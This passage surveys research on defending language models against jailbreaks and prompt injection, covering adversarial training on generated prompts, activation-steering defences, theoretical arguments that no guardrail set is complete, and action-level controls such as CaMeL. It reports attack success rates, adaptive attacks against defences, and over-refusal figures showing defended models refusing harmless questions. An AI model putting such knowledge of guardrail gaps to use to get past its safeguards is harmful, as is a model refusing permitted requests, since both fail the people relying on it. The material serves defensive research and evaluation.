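Nearly all the combined method's improvement over embedding training is against generated prompts. That test used new requests, but the same method produced the attacks and the training data. On Llama3-8B, the combined method did no better than embedding training against most of the other attacks. The main results don't test translation or rewording separately, although failures against them motivated the work. Training on generated prompts alone left the model open to another attack, which succeeded 88% of the time, so the two kinds of training protect against different attacks.

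The combined method also made the models refuse more harmless questions. On a test of questions that only sound dangerous, Llama3-8B's helpfulness score fell from 0.66 to 0.46, the same as with embedding training alone. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 0.75 to 0.46, compared with a fall to 0.54 with embedding training alone.

A theorem in the same paper bounds how much the average loss on generated prompts can differ from the average loss on real ones, provided the two distributions are close. Nobody knows how close they are, and an attacker can choose a prompt that is rare in both.

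### Coverage by simulated activations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, simulate the effects of jailbreaks inside the model, without using any jailbreak texts. They leave the language model's weights unchanged and train a small added network that shifts its activations while it runs. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Start from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses. Search for a varied set of directions that change its later behaviour consistently and are hard for the added network to correct.
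2. Train the added network to push the resulting activations back towards refusal, while leaving those of harmless requests almost unchanged.

They measured coverage by comparing the simulated activations with those of real jailbreaks. For each family of jailbreaks, they found the ten directions in which its activations vary most, then calculated the share of each simulated activation's squared length that lies along those directions. If an activation has length 5 and the part along those directions has length 3, the share is 9/25, or 36%. The coverage score is the average of the 20 highest shares.

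As this score rose during training, real jailbreaks succeeded less often. Without the adversarial search, coverage stayed low and the defence improved less. Chen and colleagues call the score a proxy, not proof of cause. It can also overstate coverage, since 20 activations all pointing the same way could score 100% while missing the other nine directions.

In their comparison on Mistral-7B, an earlier steering method, AlphaSteer, was trained on three families of jailbreaks and had an average harmfulness score of 29.6% on three other families. The new method scored 6.6% on those other three without training on any jailbreaks. When AlphaSteer was trained on all six families, its overall average was 5.9%, close to the new method's 5.3%. The simulation therefore helps mainly when the defender has no examples of the attacks the model will face. On Llama-3-8B, an older method called circuit breakers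 did slightly better than the new method, with 3.9% against 4.0%, but it refused 49.0% of harmless borderline questions, compared with 16.6% for the new method and 7.4% for the original model.

An attacker who optimised against the defended Mistral model raised the score for one type of attack from 7.1% to 12.6%, and to 15.5% when the attack also targeted the added network. Without a defence, the score was 63.3%.

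### An argument that no set of guardrails is complete

Apostol Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that this problem has no complete solution. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) claims that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. His argument rests on these premises:

- A policy divides prompts into acceptable and prohibited ones.
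- Prompts can have any length, so there are infinitely many prohibited ones. If there were a longest, adding a harmless sentence to it would give a longer one.
- Every guardrail is a computation. He includes "alignment tuning", which changes the model itself.
- A guardrail works like a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement "no program of n bits or fewer prints the prompt x". Only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true for infinitely many prohibited prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a program could search through all prohibited prompts and all proofs, stop at the first verified case, and print that prompt. This program needs a fixed number of bits plus enough to write down n (20 bits for n = 1,000,000). For a large enough n, it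 is shorter than n bits and prints x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never verify the statement for such an n, even where it is true.

This shows that some facts about the length of programs have no proof, but it does not show that a guardrail must misjudge a prompt. A policy that prohibits every prompt containing a particular word also covers infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, yet a simple word search enforces it perfectly. The proof also relies on a program that can identify the prohibited prompts, which is impossible according to the conclusion.

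Vassilev extends the argument to real models, which accept only prompts up to a maximum length. The number of prompts is finite, so a table could in principle list the correct decision for each. His practical point still holds, because nobody could build or test such a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts ten tokens long.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more precise result for filters on a model's outputs. For a model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an output is forbidden. For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections, and the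 corrected filter would decide the policy. Some rules about what code will do when it runs are undecidable, but rules about banned phrases are decidable, as is any rule about outputs of limited length.

Vassilev's theorem is about proofs, and a model that refuses a request doesn't produce or check a proof, so the theorem doesn't cover trained weights as he intends. The result of Amer and colleagues does apply to a trained model that acts as a filter, because it covers any computable filter. The same reasoning would extend to prompts if the set of prohibited prompts were undecidable. Neither result depends on how the model was trained, so neither can show whether adversarial training is worthwhile.

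Knowing that a harmful prompt exists also doesn't tell us how hard it is to find. A filter that misses one text of every length makes infinitely many mistakes, but with an alphabet of 27 symbols, it would miss only one of the roughly 200 trillion ten-character texts. Attackers don't choose texts at random, so the useful measure is how much searching an attack requires. In PIPETTE's tests on GPT-OSS-20B, the genetic search succeeded on 37 of 40 pairs before training and on 4 afterwards, with the same limit on attempts.

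### What defenders can do instead

Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing a prompt. He advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules to cover them, since a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones. Adversarial training on a growing collection of attacks is a similar approach that updates the model's weights.

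He and colleagues say that combining automated attacks with adversarial training is common practice in industry. They cite a 2025 paper on protecting Google's Gemini, a 2025 statement by OpenAI about its ChatGPT Atlas browser, and a 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI. In the title of its statement, OpenAI describes the work as "continuously hardening" the product, which fits Vassilev's view of defence as a repeated process.

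Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state a tolerated error rate for a specific kind of use and attacker, instead of promising that a model will never produce something. They also favour controlling an agent's actions over judging the text that requests them. A program that checks every action before it runs can enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions exactly. For example, a payment system can reject transfers to unapproved accounts without detecting the hidden instruction that caused them.

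Such controls can also block legitimate work. CaMeL, a related defence, draws up the agent's plan from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any untrusted material. In the PIPETTE comparison on Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded an average of 1.7% of the time against CaMeL, compared with 33.3% against the undefended agent. But under attack, the CaMeL agent completed only 37.1% of the users' tasks, while the undefended agent completed 44.5% and the PIPETTE agent 57.9%.
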